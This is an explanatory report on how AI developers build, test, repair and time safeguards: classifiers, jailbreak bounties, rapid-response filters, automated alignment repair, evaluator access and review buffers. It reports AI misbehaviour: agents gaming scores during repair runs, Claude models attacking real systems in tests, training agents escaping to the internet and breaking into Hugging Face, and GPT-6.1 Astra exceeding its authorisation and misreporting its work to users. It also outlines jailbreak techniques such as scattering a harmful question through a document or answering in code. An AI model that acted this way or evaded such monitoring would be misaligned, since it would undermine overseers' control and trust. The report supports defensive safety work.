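Anthropic did not need an interim measure for Claude Opus 4 because all the ASL-3 safeguards were ready when it announced them on 22 May 2025, as Crouse reports in *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules* (2025). Besides the safeguard classifiers, the company had built slower, more powerful classifiers that review conversations afterwards. It had a process for vetting users who needed exemptions and more than 100 security controls. It had hired outside firms to search forums and black markets for jailbreaks and stolen account keys.

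The evidence did not prove that Opus 4 needed the ASL-3 measures. Techzim's *Claude Opus 4 Pushes Boundaries* (2025) reports a trial in which people planned how to acquire a biological weapon. Those who used the model produced plans 2.53 times as good as those who had only the internet. Anthropic considered this close enough to the threshold that it could not rule out the need for ASL-3, though a better plan is still a long way from a working weapon.

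Anthropic observed that the closer a model is to a threshold, the longer it takes to determine whether the model has crossed it. If the company had waited for proof, it would have had to delay the release or give customers the model with weaker safeguards. Having the safeguards ready made it much easier to be cautious. Anthropic also wanted to start refining them as early as possible. It considered only some new models borderline, and judged that Claude Sonnet 4, from the same generation as Opus 4, was not close to the threshold.

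On 14 May, eight days before the announcement, Anthropic narrowed the security half of the standard by excluding sophisticated insiders from the attackers that ASL-3 security has to stop. These are people who have lasting access to the systems that process the weights, or who can request temporary access. The previous version had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders under a state's control. Anthropic argued that the main biological danger came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that a universal jailbreak was more likely to cause this than a theft of the weights. This reason is plausible, but revising a standard days before claiming to meet it makes it harder for outsiders to judge how much the company's preparation achieved.

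Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) argues that the company's safeguards against misuse were good enough. Anthropic interpreted the standard as requiring significant obstacles to the most likely routes to a weapon, and assumed that an attacker would need dozens of answers over weeks or months.

Some of the evidence came from a public challenge with an earlier set of classifiers. Of the 339 people who got past them on the first of eight questions about chemical weapons, only four managed all eight, taking an average of 50 hours. In automated tests shortly before launch, newer classifiers blocked 99.7 percent of about 10,000 attempts to disguise 25 harmful biology questions. These are good results, but the automated tests used known types of jailbreak, and a determined attacker would look for new ones. The classifiers Anthropic put into production were also smaller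 than those in the public challenge and had a lower target for false positives, so they may have been easier to defeat.

Anthropic expected a highly effective universal jailbreak to be publicly available on at most one day in every five to ten, which would give an attacker at most 6 to 12 days of useful access over 60 days. This would seriously hinder someone who needs regular advice, but not someone who can get a complete plan in one long session and carry it out alone. Anthropic considered such a short interaction much less useful to an attacker, but acknowledged that it was less sure of its protection if this assumption was wrong.

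### The cost of the classifiers and their successor

The published figures on added refusals and computing power come from a research version of the classifiers. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma et al., 2025) reports that this version raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 conversations, or about 19 extra refusals, and increased the computing power needed to run the model by 23.7 percent. Anthropic reported significantly fewer false positives and "moderate" computing overhead for the system it launched in May, but gave no figures.

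An average across all conversations doesn't show how often a classifier wrongly blocks biologists. In an experiment by Anthropic, a classifier wrongly blocked 17.9 percent of a set of advanced biology questions, and 21.5 percent after the company retrained it against new attacks. Anthropic thought training on more examples of harmless advanced biology could probably reduce these errors.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, January 2026) presented a successor that addressed two weaknesses in the original design, which used one classifier for prompts and another for answers. An attacker could scatter a harmful question through an innocent-looking document and have the model reassemble it, or have the model answer in coded language that looked harmless without the prompt. The new design uses an exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the prompt while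 the model is still writing.

Testers found two serious vulnerabilities in about 226,000 queries to the exchange classifier, about half the rate for the original design, which had 13 in 695,000. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because at the old rate testers would have found about four in 226,000 queries, and they could easily have found only two by chance.

The exchange classifier cost about 50 percent more to run than the original pair. To reduce the cost, Cunningham and colleagues put a smaller classifier in front of a larger one. The smaller one checks every exchange and passes about 10 percent to the larger one. It costs roughly a third as much to run, so together they cost about 43 percent (1/3 + 1/10) of what the larger one would cost if it checked every exchange.

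In the final version, a linear probe makes the first check. It takes numbers that the guarded model has already computed while processing the conversation, multiplies each by a weight set in training, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability that the exchange is harmful. Averaging over several consecutive tokens during training prevents one odd word from setting off the probe. The probe needs very little extra computation, and the whole system uses less than one-fortieth as much computation as the exchange classifier alone.

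In more than 1,700 hours of attempts, no tester found a universal jailbreak that made the final version answer all eight target questions in as much detail as an unprotected model would. But expert testers outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for the version without probes, using automated tools and a lot of effort. A bounty programme in which testers find no universal jailbreak is therefore only limited evidence about what the most capable attackers could do.

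Cunningham and colleagues found that the final version flagged 0.05 percent of traffic in a shadow deployment, in which a system checks real conversations but does not block any. This low rate makes the design practical, but it does not show that Anthropic has replaced its original classifiers with this system.

### Access for trusted users first

Some legitimate researchers need answers that a classifier blocks, so organisations that Anthropic has an established relationship with can qualify for exemptions. Anthropic checks that the organisation is genuine, has basic security and has complied with the usage policy. The exemption covers only certain classifier actions, and Anthropic continues to monitor the organisation's use and can turn the classifiers back on.

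A developer can also stage the release of a whole model, starting with a small group of trusted users and admitting more as it gains confidence in its safeguards. Anthropic's restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview in 2026 is an example. OpenAI staged access to only part of a model, withholding Astra's advanced cyber capabilities from most users.

A company can begin a restricted release before it has finished the defences a public release would need. Under the rules Anthropic adopted in October 2024, the safeguards on a generally available model had to pass intensive red-teaming, but for sufficiently trusted users the company could rely on access controls and monitoring. A restricted release also makes later corrections easier, because the developer already has an allowlist and fewer accounts to watch, and can withdraw the model without disrupting the general public.

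Vetting does not stop a thief from using a trusted customer's stolen account key, so Anthropic sets security requirements for exempt organisations and has outside firms look for leaked keys. A small group of trusted users is also likely to find fewer jailbreaks than the public would, so a restricted release without incidents is weak evidence that a general release would be safe.

### Keeping a measure in working order

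A safeguard can weaken even if nobody changes it. Classifiers learn from known attacks, and attackers look for new ones. The Frontier Model Forum expects some current safeguards to lose effectiveness or need updating as the technology develops.

A safeguard that worked for one model can also work less well for the next. Cunningham and colleagues tested how two attacks that disguise both the question and the answer affected Claude Opus 4's accuracy on difficult science questions. Accuracy fell from 74.2 percent to 49 percent with one attack and to 32.3 percent with the other. This loss currently provides some protection, because the attacker gets worse answers. A more capable model may lose less accuracy, and the same classifier would then protect it less well.

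Some safeguards depend even more closely on one model. A linear probe is trained on a particular model's internal activations, so developers have to retrain or at least recheck it for the next model. Limits on use can also become outdated. A cap of 100 prompts an hour is much less restrictive if a new model can do in one prompt what used to take ten. Monitoring models' written reasoning has also become less dependable.

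Response plans go out of date when people change jobs or engineers replace the tools the plans rely on. O'Brien and colleagues recommend updating the plans periodically and giving the whole process a clear owner. They suggest a security operations centre, a team that typically works around the clock to monitor logs, gather information about attackers and respond to incidents. The team would adjust its alerts with the people who build and use the systems, since too many false alarms may lead it to overlook real ones.

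At Anthropic, the Responsible Scaling Officer has overall responsibility. Under version 2.2 of the policy, the officer and the chief executive had to re-approve the ASL-3 safeguards at least once a year. Anthropic also said that if it learned of a change that could seriously weaken its case for the safeguards, the officer would investigate and take corrective action within 30 days. Such a change might be a new threat, a widely available jailbreak or an inconsistency between products.

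Anthropic also monitors whether its bounty still attracts testers. In 2025 it offered between $1,500 and $26,000 for a universal jailbreak, so a skilled tester who took 50 hours to find a jailbreak of the highest quality would earn $520 an hour. If the black market paid more, testers would have less reason to report jailbreaks, and Anthropic said it might then raise the rewards.

An annual review alone is too infrequent for a company that releases several models a year. The more important check comes before Anthropic deploys a substantially different model, offers an existing one in a new kind of product, or introduces a form of access, such as fine-tuning, that makes safeguards harder to enforce. The officer must then consider all the factors that could weaken the safeguards. But this rule does not explicitly require new red-teaming, so the officer could approve an old classifier for a new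 model based on old tests.

Version 3.4 requires Risk Reports in which Anthropic describes the safeguards for each model covered, discusses how effective they are and reports notable changes. About once a year, an outside reviewer checks whether the company has followed the policy's main procedures, but not whether the safeguards work. Anthropic aims to make its own red-teaming better at finding jailbreaks than all the participants in its bounty programmes combined. If it succeeds, it can retest a classifier before release without waiting for outsiders to attack it.

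Measures held in reserve need particular attention because everyday use does not reveal their faults. Customers complain when an active filter blocks legitimate work, but an inactive filter can become badly outdated without anyone noticing. A developer can reduce this problem by running a reserve classifier in shadow deployment on current traffic, which shows how many legitimate requests it would block. The developer still needs people to attack the classifier to find out which attacks it would miss.

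## Defences built after a new failure is found

Before a new failure appears, a developer can prepare everything a fix requires except an example of the failure, which it needs to train a filter against a new attack or correct a newly found fault. Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) proposed this approach for jailbreaks in *Rapid Response*. Attackers had publicly broken even the best defences within hours of release, so the researchers studied how quickly a company could adapt a filter after a successful attack instead of looking for one that blocks everything.

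### From one example to a new filter

A company can't start building a defence against a new failure until someone finds an example. The company may find one in its own logs, or an outsider may report one. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken* argues that outside researchers need effective channels for such reports. One of its authors had found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four frontier models.

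A language model then uses the example to write many more. In the version by Peng and colleagues, the model summarises how the attack works and writes similar attacks that ask for other harmful things. A classifier trained on only one example may learn its subject or wording rather than what it shares with related attacks.

The developer then trains the classifier on these variants, mixed with harmless requests. The developer could instead retrain the model that the classifier guards, but that may change the model's behaviour on every subject, so it needs wider testing. The Frontier Model Forum notes that linear probes are particularly quick to update.

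Before release, the developer checks for false refusals. A classifier scores each prompt and blocks those that score above a cut-off the developer chooses. A low enough cut-off will stop almost any attack, but it will also block many legitimate requests. Small increases in false refusals also add up. If a company issued a patch every week and each one added 0.1 percentage points, it would refuse an extra 5.2 percent of harmless requests after a year.

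Finally, once the company has approved the new classifier, engineers install it everywhere the model runs, including on partners' machines.

### The original experiment

Peng and colleagues tested the idea with six known families of attack on three language models, each with a classifier that screened prompts. They compared five defences:

- fine-tuning the classifier on the generated variants;
- having a language model write text patterns that match the attacks;
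- training a simple statistical classifier on numerical representations of the prompts;
- showing the existing classifier the five most similar known attacks whenever it judges a prompt;
- adding a protective instruction to the end of each prompt.

Fine-tuning the classifier worked best. Training it on one example from each attack family and 1,000 generated variants of each example cut the success rate of new attacks of the same kind more than 240-fold. The success rate of altered versions it had not seen fell more than 15-fold. Text patterns also worked well against attacks of the same kind, but lost much more of their effectiveness against altered versions than the classifier did.

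Averaged over familiar and altered versions, 12 percent of attacks succeeded when the researchers fine-tuned the classifier on the original examples alone, compared with 1.3 percent when they used the full set of variants.

False refusals rose only slightly, but the increase would probably be larger on requests from other sources. The researchers drew the harmless training and test requests from the same public collection of conversations, and the classifier may have adapted to it. The altered attacks also belonged to the original six families, so the experiment provides little evidence of how the defence would handle a wholly new kind of attack, or attackers who study the defence and design around it.

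Rapid response also lets the first attacks succeed, so Peng and colleagues warned against relying on it alone where a single answer could cause substantial harm.

### Later tests of the idea

*JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) tested jailbreak detectors as attacks changed. A detector trained only on the first month of data missed 4.2 percent of jailbreaks, while one that researchers kept retraining missed 0.3 percent. Both wrongly flagged 0.1 percent of harmless prompts.

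The retrained detector did equally well whether it learned from correct labels or from its own earlier judgements, which would spare a company much of the labelling. But learning from its own judgements required enough initial data and frequent retraining. With only a week of initial data, the self-trained detector caught 97.3 percent even when the researchers allowed three times as many false alarms, compared with 99.8 percent for one that had correct labels. With monthly retraining, the self-trained detector caught 95.6 percent.

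Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026) found in *Rapid Poison* that attackers who get their own examples into the pipeline can corrupt the retrained classifier, so that it blocks harmless requests or lets harmful ones through. They tested a public classifier, not Anthropic's, but Anthropic's ASL-3 safeguards use the same approach. A check on the average refusal rate could miss such damage. If 0.2 percent of traffic concerns one subject and the new classifier blocks all of it, the overall rate rises by only 0.2 percentage points. Developers therefore need to check each subject separately and retest old attacks after each update.

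Skilled human attackers are also harder to stop than a benchmark suggests. The UK AI Security Institute found universal jailbreaks for cyberattacks in every round of its tests on GPT-5.6 before launch, some within hours, according to a summary of OpenAI's account by Penligent, a security vendor. OpenAI blocked the reported attacks, but the institute expected further testing to uncover similar ones.

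### How fast a fix has to be

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy required "rapid remediation" for deployed ASL-3 models. Anthropic had to show that it would find and fix jailbreaks and other breaches promptly enough to keep the overall system from meaningfully increasing an attacker's ability to cause catastrophic harm. The policy's examples were rapid patching, reporting to law enforcement where appropriate, and keeping the necessary logs.

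The requirement does not specify how many hours or days a repair may take. Anthropic also set no pass mark for red-teaming, partly because a filter that is easier to break may be good enough if the company repairs it within hours. Without a time limit or a pass mark, an outsider can hardly say that the response or the filter has fallen short.

Anthropic expects a highly effective universal jailbreak to be public on at most one day in every five to ten. If a new one appeared every 30 days, the company would have roughly three to six days to close each one, or one to two days if one appeared every 10 days. This time starts when attackers obtain the jailbreak, so if the company takes a week to notice it and two days to repair it, attackers have nine days of access.

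Few companies publish repair times. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports one of the shortest, saying that the company fixed two flaws in ChatGPT Agent within one business day. The flaws, found by the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), could have let an attacker control the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites. The attack depended partly on ordinary software flaws, which engineers can often correct without retraining anything, so repairing a classifier may take longer.

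The UK institute's tests of OpenAI's biological safeguards are closer to the pipeline described above. From May to August 2025, the two teams met about once a week. The institute submitted more than a dozen detailed reports, and OpenAI responded to some of them by retraining classifiers. By the end, finding a universal attack required sophisticated techniques and set off so many warnings that OpenAI would probably have banned a real attacker before they found one. Repeated fixes can evidently make attacks much harder, though OpenAI did not publish how long each fix took.

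A much longer interval followed a jailbreak of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company suspended the model on 12 June, when the US government imposed export controls, and restored it on 1 July, 19 days later. The Miami Herald reports that a new classifier blocked the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases, and that CAISI tested it before the government lifted the controls. The Decoder notes that the classifier also rejected harmless programming tasks more often. The 19 days included government review and what Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, describes as a fragile truce between the company and the administration, so they don't show how long the classifier took to build.

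Attackers can be much faster. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, a tester says his team needed about 5 hours to get past one model's biological safeguards and about 10 minutes for other harmful subjects. Even a one-day repair is too slow against a team like that, but it may be fast enough against less skilled attackers, or if monitoring catches people while they are developing an attack.

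### Repairing the model itself

A filter doesn't correct a model that deceives its users or takes harmful actions on its own initiative. The developer may have to retrain it, which normally means weeks of proposing methods, running them and checking for side effects. Zhang, Sleight and Benton (2026), in *A3*, built an AI agent that makes such repairs with minimal human help. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, tested the approach more broadly, on ten failures:

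| Failure | What the model does |
|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Abandons the truth to agree with the user |
| Jailbreaks | Complies with a disguised harmful request |
| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in material it is processing |
| Power seeking | Acts covertly or harmfully to gain an unnecessary advantage |
| Deception | Under pressure, states something it otherwise treats as false |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source doesn't support |
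| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group determine what it writes |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information where it shouldn't |
| Reward hacking | Exploits a flawed measure of the goal instead of doing what the user wants |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it doesn't know |

For each failure, five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, applied it to a small open model for about 30 minutes on one chip, received a score and tried again. The agents never saw the test questions and could not copy answers from a stronger model.

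The score measured how much of the possible improvement a method achieved:

fraction closed = (new score − old score) / (best possible score − old score).

A model that improved from 60 to 90 out of 100 would close 75 percent of the gap to a perfect score. Chen and colleagues used three to five tests for each failure and combined the fractions with a geometric mean, which is zero if any fraction is zero. A method that closed 80 percent of the gap on each of two tests and none of it on a third would score zero, while an ordinary average would be 53 percent. The researchers also rejected methods that clearly made the model worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

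For all ten failures, the top method also improved results on a test that the agents had not optimised for. The gains held on models up to 4.7 times as large. But when the agents optimised for only one test, the improvement did not carry over to others. This is a serious problem for emergency repairs, because a company that has just discovered a failure may have only one test for it.

The researchers also asked 28 people with an average of 2.5 years' experience in AI safety to propose methods. Each had up to eight hours, and together they submitted 30 ideas for seven of the ten failures. The best automated method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. For deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85 percent of the gap, compared with 20 percent for the human participants.

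Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison, because the people could not test and revise their ideas. The agents' result was also the best of roughly 150 scored methods, so it is partly due to luck. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both scored above zero and passed the capability check, so the human results were easy to beat. On the other four, the agents took 8.6 hours on average to overtake the best human idea.

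Each agent cost about $4 an hour to run, while the researchers received $150 an hour. At those rates, five agents would cost about $128 for 6.4 hours and $960 for a full 48-hour run, compared with $1,200 for one researcher working eight hours. These figures leave out the chips used for training, which would cost far more for a frontier model.

In a trial closer to real use, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of the more capable Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the repaired model scored 65 percent on an automated audit of all ten failures. The released Opus 4.8, which had gone through Anthropic's full training, scored 72 percent. This suggests that a developer could have a promising repair within days. But Sonnet 5 optimised for the same audit that produced the final score, and nobody tested whether the gains from any of these repairs would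 last through extensive further training.

A monitor caught agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of the 39, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score, and none of the 39 became a reported repair. Honest agents can also mislead a company. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that automated research could look convincing but contain systematic errors that neither people nor agents notice. This danger is smaller when good tests decide whether a repair has worked, but the company then depends heavily on those tests.

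### When the symptom disappears and the cause remains

Training a model on a narrow set of bad examples can make it misbehave much more widely, an effect known as emergent misalignment. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) examined three common remedies: mixing good data with the bad, training the model afterwards on examples of helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, and inoculation prompting, which asks for the bad behaviour during training so that the model is less likely to adopt it by default. All three could make a model appear fixed in standard tests, but the broad misbehaviour returned when a prompt contained cues resembling the original bad data.

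Ordinary tests can easily miss a failure that occurs only when a prompt contains a particular cue. Suppose one prompt in 1,000 contains the cue, and the model misbehaves on 30 percent of those prompts. A test of 1,000 ordinary prompts would have a 74 percent chance of finding no failures, but the model would misbehave about 3,000 times in 10 million single-prompt conversations. A test of just 100 prompts that all contained the cue would reveal about 30 failures, but the company would have to know which cue to use.

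A fix can be useful even if it leaves the cause in place. A jailbreak filter doesn't remove the model's dangerous knowledge, but it can protect the public for as long as it keeps attackers out. Hiding a fault in the model's own behaviour is more dangerous, because the company loses its warning sign and may lift restrictions that it still needs.

In September 2026, Anthropic investigated incidents in which Claude models had attacked real systems during cybersecurity tests. It could not identify a single root cause, but found that one contributing problem, biased reasoning, had become less common in newer models, and suspected that changes to its training were responsible. Its pre-release audits had not revealed misalignment this severe, so it added tests for the behaviour, including a hacking exercise with no permitted solution. A model that passes these tests could still have the same tendency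 in other situations.

A company can check whether a repair fixed the cause of a fault by comparing the repaired model with the faulty one and, if it has one, a similar model that never had the fault. It should test them under conditions close to those in which the fault arose, and people who had no part in the repair should write some of the tests. If the repaired model does well on standard prompts but behaves like the faulty one when the original cues return, the repair has only hidden the problem.

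The company can also test the repair by trying to bring the fault back. The Frontier Model Forum notes that a few dozen harmful examples are sometimes enough to undo safety training. If the repaired model relearned the fault from 50 examples, but the model that never had it needed 2,000 to learn it, the repair would probably be superficial. Linear probes might also detect a suspicious internal state behind a harmless answer, though they can fail on unfamiliar cases.

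The most convincing evidence of what caused a fault would come from training otherwise identical models with and without the suspect data or reward, and checking whether the fault appeared only in the models trained with it. For a large model, this could take too long in an emergency. The company can prepare quicker comparisons in advance and keep its restrictions on the model until the repair has passed them.

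## How long testing and approval take

Lead time is the time from deciding that a measure is needed to having it work in production. It covers building, testing, approving and releasing the measure. The company first has to detect the warning sign and decide what it means, which uses up part of the same buffer. To know whether it can act in time, the company has to add up the time all six steps take.

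### From detection to release

A monitor that is already running can detect a problem within minutes. In September 2026, a model that OpenAI was training reached the live internet through a misconfigured network service. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the monitoring system flagged the breach within 15 minutes and that a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later.

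OpenAI also replayed the records of the Hugging Face attack through its new monitors. In the replay, the monitors alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their test environment, more than 30 hours before the agents broke into Hugging Face. This was a favourable test, because OpenAI already knew what the attack looked like. A new capability may not set off any alarm, and the company would then discover it only at the next evaluation.

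Deciding what a warning sign means usually takes days or weeks. In February 2025, shortly before the planned launch of Claude Sonnet 3.7, Anthropic's safety staff warned the chief executive, Dario Amodei, that the model might help people make biological weapons. Amodei delayed the launch, even though competitors were rushing to release their own models and he was closing a funding round that valued the company at more than $61 billion. After almost a week of extra tests, the team concluded that the model was less capable than they had feared, according to Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025), which draws on reporting by Bloomberg.

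A full assessment takes longer. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy allowed about a month for the tests and the decision. OpenAI designated GPT-6 Astra as Critical 25 days after it first publicly expressed doubts about the model.

The time needed to build a fix or safeguard varies most. OpenAI fixed two ordinary software flaws in ChatGPT Agent within one business day. Anthropic put its ASL-3 safeguards into use about three months after it launched Claude Sonnet 3.7, and it already had a research version of the classifiers to work from. A company starting from nothing would probably need longer.

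Expert red-teaming can take a month. Testers spent more than 1,700 hours attacking Anthropic's newer classifiers. Ten people working 40 hours a week would need a little over four weeks to do that, and twenty would need about two, if the company could find that many skilled testers. If the testers find a serious weakness, engineers have to fix it and the testers have to try again.

Approval under version 2.2 began with a Safeguards Report, in which Anthropic had to document each measure and argue that it met the standard. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then decided whether to go ahead. If they chose to, they first had to share the decision, the report and any feedback with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The policy set no time limit for this process, but staff can write most of the report for a prepared measure before the warning sign appears. Some other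 work can run in parallel. For example, Anthropic planned to check whether a model needed even stronger safeguards while it was still installing the ASL-3 ones.

Release is fastest when engineers can make the change in one central place, as with OpenAI's Control Room. Raj (2026), in *Stopped in 35 secs*, explains that every research job receives an ID from the Control Room. Whenever the job requests output from a model, the software running the model checks that the ID is still authorised. An order to stop cancels the ID. The cancellation can take up to 35 seconds to apply because the system caches authorisations to cope with the number of requests. If the Control Room fails, the software refuses every request, so research stops instead of continuing unsupervised.

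### Which tests can be ready in advance

A company can keep automated tests ready to run at any hour, including question sets, exploit benchmarks, honeypot tests, libraries of old jailbreaks and collections of harmless requests for measuring false refusals. Even these tests need some preparation for each model, such as the basic fine-tuning that version 2.2 required to help the model follow instructions and use tools. A company can have the data and code for this ready, but it can't fine-tune a model until the model exists.

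OpenAI adopted more automated testing in 2025 to keep up with frequent model updates, and supplemented it with in-depth reviews. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* notes that the change followed reports that the company had significantly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4. Johannes Heidecke, who led OpenAI's preparedness work, said automation had helped the company strike "a good balance". A shorter review may work just as well for dangers that the automated tests cover, but it leaves less time to notice others.

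*Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes limited internal use of a model trained to work on tasks for long periods. Employees saw new kinds of failure that the existing pre-release evaluations had missed. OpenAI paused access to the model and used the failures to design new evaluations. It could not have prepared those evaluations in advance, because nobody knew which failures to test for.

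Other tests depend on people or laboratories. Experts have to look for new jailbreaks, judge whether an answer would help someone make a weapon, and supervise trials in which novices attempt a task with and without the model. More staff can speed up red-teaming, but a trial that gives participants eight weeks to complete a laboratory task takes at least eight weeks, however many people take part. The company can start such a trial sooner if it signs contracts, vets testers, obtains ethical approval and reserves a laboratory in advance.

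Slow tests are therefore more useful for deciding whether to lift a restriction than whether to impose one. A company can restrict a model based on quick tests, start the laboratory trial, and relax the restriction if the results are reassuring.

### How long outside evaluators get

Outside evaluators sometimes find a weakness within hours, as the UK AI Security Institute did with GPT-5.6. A short test that finds nothing is much less informative, since the testers may have run out of time.

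In 2026, evaluators also began to spend months inside AI companies. METR worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, about 11 weeks, and published its findings a week later, as a critical post on techtrenches.dev recounts. On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo will have a team of six at OpenAI for four months, according to thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. It will assess four claims:

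- training did not reward models for working against their developers;
- rigorous tests do not bring out such behaviour;
- models have not attempted it during internal use;
- OpenAI would be able to detect the reasoning behind it.

ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the other three firms have different tasks. METR will examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, Goodfire will analyse models during training, and Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests.

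Assessments that last months are too slow for deciding whether each new model is ready for release. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, in the middle of METR's stay, and new versions of Fable and Mythos 48 days later. An evaluator who stays for months can judge how good a company's testing and monitoring are, but the company still needs quicker tests for individual models.

The evaluators' access matters as much as their time. OpenAI gives its assessors unreleased models, source code, training data and discussions with researchers, depending on what each assessment needs. But in Head Topics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, objects that the assessors have very narrow scopes and can't read the company's internal messages. If an employee not on an approved list contacts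 Apollo's team, the team has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replies that no standards yet exist for such evaluations, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with them.

Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. Either could take up much of a four-month stay. OpenAI may ask Apollo to leave out confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how any omissions affect its conclusions.

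### Whether the buffer is long enough

A simple calculation shows whether a company has time to respond. Suppose a dangerous capability doubles every D months, and that the level at which the danger begins is b times the level at which the trigger fires. Crossing the buffer takes log₂(b) doublings. If the company tests every T months, a model might reach the trigger level just after a test, so the company could lose the whole interval before it notices. In the worst case, the time left is:

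time available = D × log₂(b) − T.

With D = 4, b = 4 and tests every three months, crossing the buffer takes two doublings, or eight months, so at least five months remain after detection. That is too short for a safeguard that takes six months to build, but long enough for one that the company has already built and that needs only six weeks of testing and approval. Even if the company first spends a month interpreting the test result, it has about two and a half months to spare.

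These numbers are illustrative, and the result is sensitive to them. The table shows how the result changes with the doubling time and the interval between tests, for a fixed fourfold buffer.

| Capability doubles every | Time to cross the buffer | Time left, tests every 3 months | Time left, monthly tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 12 months | 9 months | 11 months |
| 4 months | 8 months | 5 months | 7 months |
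| 2 months | 4 months | 1 month | 3 months |

If the doubling time falls from four months to two, the time left falls from five months to one, because the company still loses three months between tests. Even the finished safeguard would then arrive too late, unless the company tested every month.

METR found that this kind of acceleration may already have happened at Anthropic. It estimated that capability on well-specified tasks was improving about twice as fast as before (range 1.3 to 3 times), and that around 80 percent of the speed-up probably came from Anthropic's own use of AI. If a doubling time of four months fell to a third of that, a model could cross a fourfold buffer in less than three months, and quarterly tests might miss the crossing. The estimate doesn't cover any particular dangerous ability, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative.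 Still, a company that set its testing schedule a year ago has good reason to review it.

The same formula gives the buffer a company needs. With D = 4 and quarterly tests, a finished safeguard that needs two and a half months of assessment, testing and approval requires a buffer of about 2.6. If the company must also spend six months building the safeguard, the buffer rises to about 7.3, so the trigger has to fire at a much lower level of capability and will produce more false alarms. A company that builds a safeguard early can therefore wait for stronger evidence before using it.

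The formula assumes that capability grows smoothly, but a new model can be a large jump from the last one. Suppose the trigger fires at a score of 1 and the danger begins at 4. The current model scores 0.9, and the next, which is five times as capable, scores 4.5. No finished model falls within the buffer, so the trigger fires when the danger is already present. Tests on partly trained versions may give some notice, though later training can add abilities that those versions lacked.

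At that point, the company can gain time only by holding the new model back. The delay would be six weeks if the safeguard needed only testing and approval, or about seven and a half months if the company also had to build it. Competitive pressure makes the shorter delay much easier to accept. Withholding the model from the public is not enough if the danger comes from employees using it or from theft of its weights, so the company may also have to restrict internal access.

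### Reviews before each stage

On 18 November 2026, OpenAI described safety reviews between research, internal use and external use. Holding a model back is a normal possible outcome of each review. Internal use needs its own review because employees can give the model access to the wider internet, the messaging service Slack, and the company's code and infrastructure. IT之家 reports that OpenAI watches for models that get around security restrictions or send sensitive data to unauthorised places. OpenAI acknowledges that requiring stronger evidence slows releases.

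Under OpenAI's 2025 *Preparedness Framework*, a Safety Advisory Group of senior staff recommends which safeguards a model needs, the company's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. Because the leadership can overrule the group, a review protects the public only if executives are willing to delay a product.

On 28 September 2026, the day before its annual developer conference, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra as planned. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its scope and authorisation, according to The Citizen. It also fell short in how it reported its work to users. The second fault makes the first more serious, because a user who gets an inaccurate report may not notice that the model exceeded its instructions.

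OpenAI shelved the model because of its behaviour, without claiming that it had crossed a new capability threshold. A review that considered only dangerous abilities could have approved it. The decision is good evidence that OpenAI's release review can stop a major product even at an awkward moment. But OpenAI was already under intense scrutiny for its agents' unauthorised access to outside systems, and it is less clear that the review would have stopped the model under less scrutiny. Jain also described a bar for releasing the model to users, which is separate from whether employees may use it.

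### Safety cases before training continues

A review before release comes too late if a model can do harm during training. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, in which they train a model by rewarding successful answers and actions. OpenAI made this proposal on the day it confirmed that it was holding back GPT-6.1 Astra.

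Ideally the documentation would be a safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Industries such as aviation and nuclear power already use safety cases. OpenAI's guidelines for AI training cover technical safeguards, operational practices and investigations of misalignment incidents. A developer might have to explain what keeps a model off the internet, who responds to an alert at night, and what the company learned from any previous model escape.

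OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and accepts that they may be hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because AI models develop complex new properties at each level of capability. A safety case for a training run has to cover a model that will be different when the run ends, whereas engineers can test a new aircraft part against well-understood stresses. The case therefore needs revising as training proceeds, and it should go back for approval after a serious incident.

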